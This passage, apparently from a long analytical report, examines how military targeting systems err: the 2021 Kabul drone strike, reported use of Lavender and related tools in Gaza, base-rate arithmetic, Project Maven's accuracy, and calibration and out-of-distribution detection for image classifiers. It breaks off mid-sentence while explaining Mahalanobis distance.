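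Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. General Frank McKenzie, then head of Central Command, said in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that leaders at the airport and in the strike cell, the team running the drone operation, received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. Some of them conflicted. A recurring warning was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Corolla. He said as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to the group.

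At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there, and its occupants took a bag from a man. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it was a computer bag, the kind the airport bomber had used. The drones followed the car for the next eight hours. At 11:19 the men unloaded bags and jugs at a compound that housed an office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation. At about the same time, US forces learned from intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.

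That afternoon, men loaded the car with items that analysts took for explosives. According to Truthout, relaying the New York Times's account of Central Command's investigation, analysts thought one package contained explosives because of its size and how carefully the men handled it. The analysts also thought the driver's erratic route was an attempt to avoid surveillance.

At 4:51 p.m. the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the aid organisation, backed the car into the compound of his family's house. It was about three kilometres from the airport, the closest the car had come all day. A man walked up to the car, and the strike team took him for a co-conspirator. The team chose to strike while the car was stationary because they thought this would reduce the risk to civilians, and the missile hit at 4:53.

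McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, but also said his forces had no time to study the pattern of life, meaning people's routines at a place over days or weeks. Both statements can be true, because the team had watched the car for eight hours but had only two minutes to see who was in the courtyard with it.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken a direct part, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). The review found that video from two minutes before launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed the child at the time, CBS News reports. Said told reporters that the child was visible only to someone looking for one, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). The video was live, so its age of information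 was close to zero, yet by launch the belief that no civilians were present had been wrong for at least two minutes.

Said found no violation of law and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown", which involved many people. One cause was confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Another was poor communication. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that understanding of the wider situation did not spread beyond a "bubble" in the strike cell.

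Janes reports that Said saw no reason to question the intelligence. He thought the failure was probably in connecting it to a particular house and car. McKenzie had earlier maintained that the first compound was an ISIS-K site, because militants fired rockets from it less than a day later. Even if he was right, a visit to the compound was weak evidence about a driver.

Confirmation bias can build up over a day of watching, as an invented example shows. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 against a car being the attacker's, and a crew then sees five acts, such as loading containers. If each act is 1.5 times as likely from an attacker as from an ordinary driver, and the acts are independent, the crew should multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, which gives about a 7 per cent chance that the car is the attacker's. If the crew treats each act as four times as likely from an attacker, it will put the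 chance at 91 per cent. McKenzie said the "cumulative force" of the day's intelligence had led to the decision to strike. Adding up evidence is reasonable, but small exaggerations at each step can compound into a large error.

Vergun's *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul* reports that the review recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during missions, and a reassessment of how crews check for civilians before a strike. Said noted that his review team had weeks to study the data that the strike team had to absorb in hours. That is a reason to have one person look only for civilians while someone else follows the suspect.

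Sources disagree about how far the case applies to other strikes. Said warned against drawing wider conclusions from a "very unique" event. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls his findings remarkably narrow and argues that the case raises doubts about the drone programme's basic methods. McKenzie expected future strikes in Afghanistan to allow more time for surveillance. More time would probably have shown Ahmadi driving home to his family in the evenings, but it would also have given a crew that had already made up its mind about him more ambiguous errands to interpret.

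### Walls, frame edges and intent

Drone cameras show roofs and courtyards. Infrared cameras measure surface heat and generally cannot show people behind a solid wall. A crew therefore has to estimate who is inside a building by watching the doors, and it can miss people who entered before it started watching. If a family of six went in before dawn and the drone arrived at nine, the crew could watch all day, see nobody enter, and wrongly conclude that the house was empty.

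Crews also have to choose between detail and width. If a video image 1,920 pixels wide covers 100 metres of ground, each pixel covers about five centimetres, so a child seen from above might be eight pixels across. But a car driving at 50 kilometres an hour would get from the edge to the centre in under four seconds. Widening the view to a kilometre would give about 36 seconds' warning, but the child would be smaller than one pixel. A second camera with a wider view can help if somebody is watching it and can warn the crew in time.

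Live video does not record intent. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account based on real technology, describes software that flags a disused community centre because unmarked trucks come and go. Continuous video would show more precisely when the trucks came and went, but someone would still have to find out what they were carrying and why.

### Lost links and too few cameras

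When an enemy jams a drone's link, the picture may freeze, and a frozen picture of a quiet yard looks just like a live one. A clock showing the age of the last frame would at least tell the crew that the feed has stopped. Zanni and colleagues model unreliable links by assuming that each request for an update succeeds with a fixed probability, regardless of what is happening at the source. Jamming breaks that assumption because defenders have most reason to jam when they expect an attack, so failures cluster when the crew most needs a new observation.

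Someone has to decide beforehand what a weapon does if it loses contact. If it carries on, jamming removes the last chance to cancel the strike, but if it aborts, an enemy can stop strikes by jamming, so commanders have a reason to prefer the more dangerous setting of carrying on. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that people set out in advance what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for them to follow, much as patients use medical directives to state their wishes before they lose the capacity to decide. A military version could require a weapon to abort unless it has received a recent enough observation. But a directive also relies on old information, and it can only cover changes its drafters thought of. Devitt also cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and switch them off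 in time, but a jammed link makes this impossible once the weapon is on its way.

Cameras are scarce even when every link works. McKenzie said his forces tracked many other people on the day of the Kabul strike, but none as closely as the men in the Corolla, because resources were limited. The shortage gets worse as software proposes more targets. A drone that watches 20 buildings in turn, for a minute each, leaves each one unwatched for 19 minutes at a time. If people arrive at a building at random, twice an hour on average, there is a 47 per cent chance that someone enters during that gap.

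Checking every site equally often is not always the best use of a camera. Zanni and colleagues developed a method that ranks sources by the value of observing each one again, given what the observer last saw and when. A military could use such a ranking to send its cameras first to the places most likely to have changed. But the method assumes that sources change independently, and a single evacuation order could fill dozens of empty buildings in the same afternoon.

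## Context that the data do not contain

Even a perfectly timed photograph of the compound wouldn't show that the men loading crates work for a relief charity. The software can't recover that fact unless somebody has recorded the men's employer in data it can read.

### Why more computation does not help

If two men have identical records, a model has to give them the same score, even if one is a fighter and the other a delivery driver. Suppose 100 men share one pattern of calls, movements and contacts, and 30 of them are fighters. The most accurate score a model can give each man is 30 per cent. An army that treats all 100 as fighters is wrong about 70 of them, and one that treats none as fighters is wrong about 30. Statisticians call the lowest possible error rate on given data the Bayes error, and for these men it is 30 per cent. A larger model may get closer to that limit but cannot go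 below it.

Information theory has a general version of this result, the data processing inequality. Let Y be a man's true status, X his record, and Z whatever the software computes from the record. Then:

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can preserve or reduce the information in the record about the man's status, but it can't add to it.

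More computation still helps when a record holds clues that nobody has found. Software might detect that 30 of the 100 phones always go silent together, which would mean the records were not identical. Language models need more care because they can fill a gap in the data with a plausible sentence. If most of the crates in a model's training text belonged to armies, the model may write that the crates in this yard do too, and a reader could easily mistake that guess for a fact.

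### Proxies, labels and unrecorded civilian life

Armed groups rarely publish membership lists, so militaries infer membership from proxies, which are measurable signs that tend to accompany it. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, described a "target machine" that works this way in a 2021 book. As Human Rights Watch (2024) summarises it, the signs that could raise suspicion include a person's social connections, sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

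Someone who keeps changing phones in peacetime may be hiding something, but *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that in a war people lose their phones, lend them to relatives and flee their homes. Changing phones then becomes common among civilians, and a model trained before the war will give it too much weight. Social connections can also mislead. Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who has advised the United Nations on AI, warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) that a system could mark someone who merely went to the same school as a fighter.

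The phone is a proxy for its owner, so mistakes about who is carrying it compound the model's mistakes about whom to mark. If 90 per cent of the owners a model marks are the right targets, and 90 per cent of their phones are still with them, only about 81 per cent of the people holding those phones are the right targets, assuming the two errors are independent.

A model also reproduces the judgments of the people who labelled its training examples. Suppose analysts labelled every employee of a ministry a militant because an armed group ran the ministry. The model will learn to flag people who behave like ministry employees as militants. A test that uses the same analysts' labels will not expose the mistake, because those labels rest on the same definition.

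Records of civilian life are less detailed, partly because intelligence services mostly study their enemies. Devitt (2022) warns that if engineers spend most of their time categorising military targets and little on protected objects, the system will not prioritise seeing or protecting civilians. A detector with 40 categories of armoured vehicle and none for bakeries can only label a bakery as a building. Watching everybody does not fully solve this, because a phone log may show that two men spoke 12 times in a week but not that they were planning a wedding.

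An object can also be protected one day and a lawful target the next. An ambulance looks much the same whether it carries a patient or ammunition. Viveros Álvarez gives the example of a system that comes to treat all ambulances or school buses as legitimate targets after fighters misuse one.

### Legal judgments that depend on these facts

Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, whether an act counts as direct participation depends on whether it is likely to cause enough harm, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether its objective purpose, regardless of the person's state of mind, is to support one side at the other's expense. Driving ammunition to soldiers at a firing position would normally count, but driving bread to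 them would not, even though the two journeys could produce identical location data.

Under the guidance, members of an armed group can be targeted at any time only if their continuing role is to fight. The Israeli military uses a broader test. In its statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says that anyone identified as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, is a lawful target. Even under that test, a person does not become a member by knowing one or by holding a civilian job in a government that Hamas runs.

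The laws of war ban attacks on people who surrender and on fighters whose wounds leave them unable to fight. A software score based on months of phone data does not show whether someone has surrendered or been wounded. A camera may show raised hands, but someone still has to decide whether the person is surrendering.

An attacker considering a power station or telephone exchange that serves both soldiers and civilians needs to know how much it contributes to military action and what destroying it would achieve. The rules for hospitals are stricter. A hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian role, to harm the enemy, and generally only after a warning has gone unheeded. Under the Protocol, lightly armed guards and wounded soldiers receiving treatment do not count as such use, so a picture of armed men at the door is weak evidence that a hospital has lost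 its protection.

The judgment about excessive civilian harm also depends on how many people are inside a building, which its target record may not show.

### Lavender and the tracking of people to their homes

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, is the most detailed public account of software that scores people. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and describes Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

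According to the officers, Lavender took surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for them in everyone else. Officers set the threshold score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people, but the number depended on the threshold. One senior officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold.

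Human Rights Watch found a likely description of the method in a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200. It believes the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, trains on known members plus a much larger group whose status nobody has established. There are no confirmed civilians to learn from. A common version assumes that the known members are typical of all members, which gives:

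P(on file as a member | record) = c × P(member | record)

Here c is the share of all members the military already knows about. Suppose 2 per cent of the people with a certain kind of record are on file as members. If the military knows half of all members, 4 per cent of those people are members. If it knows only a tenth, 20 per cent are. The ranking of people is the same either way, but a given threshold corresponds to a probability of membership five times higher in the second case. The software can't work out c from these data without further assumptions.

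Nobody outside the military knows how Lavender dealt with this problem. But the assumption that known members were typical looks doubtful, because an officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The labels were reportedly flawed too, as a source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Officers said the software sometimes marked police, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

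#### Where the 10 per cent figure comes from

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists after only a brief check that each target was male, without examining the underlying intelligence.

A random sample of that size is large enough to be informative, since the margin of error with 300 people would be about three or four percentage points. But the staff were checking affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than being a lawful target. If they counted a civil defence worker as affiliated, they recorded a civilian as a correct identification. The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time, and lowering the threshold would normally add weaker cases.

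TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish state broadcaster's summary of a later +972 investigation, multiplies 10 per cent by 37,000 to get about 3,700 wrongly marked people. This figure fairly illustrates the scale, but the true number could be well above or below it, and it counts people the software marked, not people killed in strikes. The officers' accounts of how long the mass strikes lasted also conflict. One said the heavy bombing of junior militants happened only in the war's first week or two, which would be before or around the time others said the army approved automatic use of the lists.

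#### "Where's Daddy?" and the delay before the strike

Officers fed names from Lavender into other software, including a tool called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted them when a marked person entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but couldn't confirm other technical details. The tool tracked phones, and the senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the army then bombed that man at home with his family.

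Some strikes came hours after the alert. In one case that an officer described to +972 Magazine, the army understood that the target was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three officers said they had seen a strike on a family home when the intended target was not there.

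#### Counting the people inside

The officers said that software also estimated how many civilians would be in each house. It took the number of people who lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five.

An accurate average for a neighbourhood could still be wrong for every house in it. For example, 100 houses might have ten residents each before half the people leave and the other 500 crowd into the 25 sturdiest houses, 20 to a house. The software would estimate five people in each house. That average would be right, but 75 houses would be empty and the other 25 would each hold four times the estimate. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

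TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, relaying a Washington Post investigation, describes software that compared the number of active phones in an area with its population to help decide whether to bomb 50 buildings. The software approved the bombing if less than a quarter of the population seemed to be present. Soldiers said it did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Before the war, Gaza had about 1.04 million mobile subscriptions, or 45 for every 100 residents. A direct comparison could suggest that more than half the population was missing when everyone was at home. Engineers could correct for that ratio, but the number of active phones per resident would change again once power cuts left people unable to charge them.

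#### The military's denial, and what has come out since

The Israeli military denies much of this account. In a statement in The Guardian, it says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people confirmed as eligible for attack. It says its directives require analysts to verify every target independently and require a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike. The military also rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

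The Israel Defense Forces' denial that it uses any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which one of its officers described software for finding new suspects. He also stressed that people make the decisions. The public evidence on how carefully they made those decisions during the war is mainly testimony from unnamed officers. The military's account and this testimony can both be partly true, since directives may require checks that officers under pressure skip. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the evidence points to the military using AI more for speed than accuracy, but says outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

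New material on Lavender appeared in 2026, but no independent audit did. In June, Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper arguing that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. In an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock describes Lavender's score as the probability of membership in militant groups "or closeness to" them. If she is right, the score groups together people the army may lawfully attack and people it may not. The documentary *Naza* adds soldiers' testimony, but one of its directors, Yuval Abraham, also wrote the 2024 investigation, so the film isn't fully independent of it.

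The later +972 investigation may matter more for measuring error. According to TRT Haber, it found that when a strike killed someone the software had marked, the military recorded that person as a "terrorist". If so, the military can't tell from its own files how often it was wrong, and if it trained a model on them, its past mistakes would count as confirmed successes. The officers had already said in 2024 that the army no longer checked who had died in strikes on junior targets.

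### When fighters are rare

"90 per cent accurate" can mean that nine in ten of the people a system marks are fighters, which is roughly what the Lavender sample reportedly measured. It can also mean that the system finds nine in ten of all fighters. A system can find that many and still be wrong about most of the people it marks, as with the rocket launchers among 10,000 vehicles.

Take 100,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. A classifier finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 per cent of everyone else. It marks 90 fighters and 999 other people, so only about 8 per cent of its marks are right. In general, if p is the share of fighters in the population, s the share of fighters the classifier finds, and f the share of others it wrongly marks:

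Share of marks that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Keeping the same classifier and changing only the number of fighters gives:

| Fighters per 100,000 people | Correct marks | False marks | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

If a force tests its software on a group with many fighters and then applies it to a whole city, the software will wrongly mark far more people as fighters than the test suggested.

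Lowering the threshold can do even more damage than the average shows. Suppose a lower threshold in the first row finds 95 fighters instead of 90 but wrongly marks 2 per cent of the others instead of 1 per cent. This adds five fighters and 999 other people, so about one in 200 of the new marks is right.

The same arithmetic shows that the reported Lavender result requires a very low rate of wrong marks. Assume, for illustration, that 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people were militants. If 90 per cent of 37,000 marks were right, the software wrongly marked 3,700 of the other 2.26 million people, or about one in 600. Had it wrongly marked one in 100 while finding the same number of militants, only about 60 per cent of its marks would have been right. A rate as low as one in 600 is possible, particularly with so much surveillance data, but a check that counted affiliated civilians as militants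 would also produce a rate that low.

### Would analysts without AI do better?

Defenders of these systems reply that people face the same gaps. In an opinion piece for Israel National News, which Lebanon24 summarises, Amy Neustein argues that human analysts have biases too, and that Israel had to work quickly because Hamas held more than 240 hostages and allies were pressing for a shorter campaign. She thinks the army might have turned to cruder methods without automation. The senior officer who spoke to +972 Magazine said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

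Part of this is clearly right. An unrecorded fact is unavailable to analysts and software alike, and confirmation bias can make people misuse the extra sources they have, as it did before the Kabul strike. Devitt, who is critical of much military AI, accepts that good teams of people and software could make it easier to protect civilians.

An analyst who notices that a file lacks the name of a phone's owner can stop and find out who it is. Software can do this only if someone designs it to report missing information and allows time to find it. Before the war, according to +972 Magazine's sources, officers cross-checked the evidence against each person they planned to kill at home, and the list held a few dozen senior commanders. The army then extended the policy to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. Much of the shortage of analysts' time resulted from that decision.

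Software might well do better than rushed analysts who have to name tens of thousands of targets, but that would not make it better than careful analysts with a short list, or than leaving doubtful people off the list. No public study compares the error rates of these options on the same cases.

### Context that militaries could add

Some of the missing facts are easy to record. Education and health authorities know which buildings are schools and clinics. Planners with a school's timetable would have known that Saturday morning was the wrong time to hit anything near a classroom in Minab. Aid organisations often notify armies of their buildings, vehicles and routes so that nobody attacks them. All of this can go into a database with a source and an expiry date, sooner for a convoy than for a hospital.

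Adding missing context to the data does not guarantee that the person choosing the target will see it. In April 2024, Israeli strikes killed seven World Central Kitchen workers in Gaza, although the charity had coordinated its movements with the military. Other civilians, such as a family sheltering in a vacant shop, have notified no one, so a target record should distinguish "no civilians" from "nobody has checked". If software treats an empty field as "no civilians", missing context will make a target look safer to strike.

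Other questions remain even when every data field is filled in. Commanders may know exactly what a man did for an armed group and still disagree about whether it was direct participation in hostilities. They may agree that a strike would kill six civilians and disagree about whether that is excessive, because there is no common unit for comparing lives with military advantage. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that the army dealt with this early in the war by allowing up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, while the military says it assesses every strike individually. Software can apply a fixed limit instantly, but the limit does not measure what killing a particular man would achieve, which the law requires a commander to weigh against the lives of the people around him.

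## Confident mistakes in image recognition, and how a model can flag them

A model can also misread the image itself, for example by labelling a lorry carrying irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher. If it reports low confidence in the label, an analyst has a reason to look again. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described an experimental target recogniser that reported 90 per cent confidence but was right about 25 per cent of the time.

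According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program began with oblique views of one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Makers of driverless cars can address that problem by photographing more pedestrians from more angles, but an adversary's missiles are much harder to photograph. Researchers therefore increasingly generate artificial training images from the real ones they have.

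### Accuracy figures for Maven

Maven's accuracy has also depended heavily on where its users pointed it. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that an algorithm for drone video identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into the project's first combat trials, around the end of 2017. But Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a 2026 book on the project, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that analysts in Somalia quickly stopped using the early algorithms. The software assessed each frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off. The two accounts may describe different versions, but both could be true of the same one. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds an object in 80 per cent of frames misses it in six frames every second.

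The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, still relied on these figures. They are now out of date because developers have retrained the models. "Accuracy" could also mean either the share of objects the software found or the share of its labels that were right.

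Later figures come mostly from Manson's reporting. She told The Wire China that algorithms trained on desert footage fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, gives the same models' accuracy in Afghanistan as 70 per cent. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent because the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Scores recovered after the vendors retrained the algorithms on new satellite images, but that took time, and a single algorithm can need 10,000 labelled images.

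Retraining did not remove the false positives. The review adds that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, someone would have to dismiss about 1,000 wrong detections in an area ten kilometres by ten. In 2023, the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships. Maven can now recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration, but Manson says its accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

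The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), however, which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved the models to meet or exceed human performance, although it gives no figures. The review of Manson's book also describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, while Maven took less than a second on the same video. One anecdote is weak evidence of average performance, but it shows how a detector that often gets labels wrong could still prevent a death by drawing attention to something.

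Camouflage mostly makes models miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged, according to Livingstone's article in Air Force Times. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that combat footage of Russia's Lancet-3 drones did not show them going after camouflaged targets. Missing a target does not itself put civilians at risk, but lowering the detection threshold to find hidden vehicles can, because it adds false positives. Matviyuk's company and the other Ukrainian drone makers Livingstone interviewed leave the final decision to strike to a person.

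### Why a model stays confident on unfamiliar images

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as NGA's director in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, said that Maven informs the people who approve strikes of "levels of confidence". He also said his analysts look for objects that fill about 0.00002 per cent of the image, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise. In an image of 100 million pixels, such an object would cover about 20, and a change of light or angle could alter all of them.

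Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The images may change while the correct labels stay the same, as when snow covers a tank. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The mix of objects can also change, for example when a force moves its software from an army base to a city. Or the correct label can change while the image stays the same, as when a clinic moves into a barracks without altering the exterior.

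To see why confidence survives these changes, it helps to look at how a classifier computes it. A typical model gives the image a score for each label it knows, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If z₁ to z_K are the scores for K labels:

P(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the labels are launcher, lorry and bus, and their scores are 4, 1 and 1. Softmax gives launcher a probability of 91 per cent. If an object resembles none of the three and every score drops by 10, to −6, −9 and −9, launcher still gets 91 per cent, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The probabilities must also add up to 100 per cent across the available labels, so if the object is a crane and there is no label for cranes, the model still divides the full 100 per cent among launcher, lorry and bus.

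An unfamiliar image can even raise the model's confidence. Doubling the original scores to 8, 2 and 2 raises the probability for launcher to 99.5 per cent, and an image with unusually strong features can have roughly that effect. The usual training objective keeps rewarding wider gaps between scores after the model has the label right, and it doesn't constrain how the model scores images unlike any it has seen.

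A model's internal features can also hide a problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numerical features. Under simulated bad imaging conditions, the features from encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures changed less than those from encoders trained on everyday photographs, but lost just as much of the information the task needed. When features barely change, the final layer's confidence can stay high even though the picture has become much harder to read.

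### Expected calibration error

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated detector is correct about 80 per cent of the time when its score is 0.8, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model is from that. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

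ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total number of predictions. If every prediction in the Air Force test had a confidence of 90 per cent, they would all go into one bin, and the ECE would be |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65. If 90 per cent was the average confidence, the ECE would be at least 0.65, because splitting predictions into bins cannot make the weighted gap smaller. An analyst who trusted the program's confidence would expect 100 mistakes in 1,000 detections, when there would actually be 750.

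Lehmann and colleagues found smaller but still large errors. On two sets of aerial and satellite images, ADVANCE and RESISC45, the average ECE was about 0.02 with clean images. Under heavy simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the encoders trained on overhead imagery and 0.25 for the general-purpose ones. Training on overhead imagery therefore did not protect the models from overconfidence, and may have made it worse in cloud. A buyer could easily miss this, because none of the 152 papers the researchers examined on such models reported a calibration measure, and the models' ranking on clean images did little to predict their ranking under severe corruption.

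These tests used artificial cloud and civilian categories, so the exact values may not carry over to military detectors, but the results point in the same direction as Simpson's account. Shift can also make a model underconfident, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, and the error can vary with an object's class, size or position in the image.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a model is useful. If a model is right 25 per cent of the time and reports 25 per cent confidence for every image, its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores can't help an analyst separate correct labels from wrong ones. ECE can also be zero because opposite errors cancel out in the average. This happens if a model reports 80 per cent confidence for every image and is right about all the desert images and 60 per cent of an equal number of town images. The model is underconfident on desert images and overconfident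 on images of towns, where most of the civilians are.

### Recalibration

The easiest remedy is to correct the model's confidence afterwards, without changing the model. Temperature scaling divides all the model's scores for a held-out set of labelled images by one number, T, chosen so that the resulting confidences fit the labels as well as possible. With T = 2, scores of 4, 1 and 1 become 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the confidence in launcher drops from 91 to 69 per cent. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the scores, so launcher still wins and the model makes the same mistakes as before, but with lower confidence.

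That can be enough to trigger a second look, provided the new images resemble the held-out ones. A value of T fitted in clear weather will usually be too small for heavy cloud. Lehmann and colleagues found that temperature scaling could not counteract the loss of calibration under distribution shift. Fitting T again requires labelled images from the new conditions, and a force in the first days of a war may have none. Softmax also gives the most likely of K labels a probability of at least 1/K, so a model that chooses among three labels can't report less than 33 per cent confidence, even if it is right only 25 per cent of the time.

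Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts held-out predictions by score and fits a non-decreasing step function that maps each score to the share of predictions that were correct. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study by Kuzucu and colleagues in which isotonic regression improved calibration on foggy street scenes, although the detector still became worse at locating objects. Recalibrating the scores does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely.

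*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the correction respond to the image. Its calibrator also uses the density of a detector's internal features, meaning how common similar features were in the training data, so it can adjust the confidence of a detection whose features were rare. The method beat standard recalibration on both familiar and shifted data, with one driving detector that used cameras and another that used laser scanners. It is uncertain whether it would work as well on overhead images, because it needs unusual images to produce unusual features, and in the satellite encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested, they often did not.

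### Ensembles

An ensemble runs the same image through several models, usually copies of one design trained from different random starting points. It reports the average of their probabilities and a measure of how much those probabilities differ. If five models assign the label "launcher" probabilities of 95, 90, 85, 30 and 20 per cent, the average is 64 per cent, and an analyst can see from the spread that the models have learned different rules for this kind of image.

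Disagreement between models helps flag mistakes only when the models fail in different ways. If each of five models were wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently, all five would be wrong on about one image in 100,000. But if all five learned only from oblique views of missiles, an overhead view could mislead them all, and their agreement would make the mistake look correct. Deep ensembles did not counteract the damage from shift in tests by Lehmann and colleagues. They also need several times the computing power of a single model, which is a problem aboard a small drone.

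Lehmann and colleagues had more success with a Gaussian-process probe, a final layer designed to become less certain far from its training examples. It roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. That may be worthwhile for a force that often works under cloud. Given the averages above, tripling would add about 0.05 to ECE in clear conditions, while halving would remove 0.12 to 0.22 in heavy cloud. The remaining error would still be too large to accept the model's confidence scores as they stand.

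### Scores that flag unfamiliar images

Unlike classification, out-of-distribution detection checks whether an image resembles the training data at all. The detector uses one of several methods to compute a score for each image, and flags the image if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest uncertainty score subtracts the model's highest softmax probability from 1, so a prediction at 91 per cent scores 0.09. This takes almost no computation, but softmax can give a high probability to an object unlike anything in the training data. If the model assigns 91 per cent to both that object and a familiar launcher, both score 0.09, and the score can't distinguish them.

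An energy score uses the raw scores before softmax removes their overall level:

Energy = −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Higher energy means a less familiar image. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 give an energy of about −4.1, while −6, −9 and −9 give about 5.9, so this method separates the two images that softmax could not. But the usual training objective depends only on the differences between scores and does not directly set their overall level, so an unfamiliar image may happen to get high scores and low energy.

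Distance methods look at the features instead. A common one, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features f lie from the average μ for each label, and takes the nearest:

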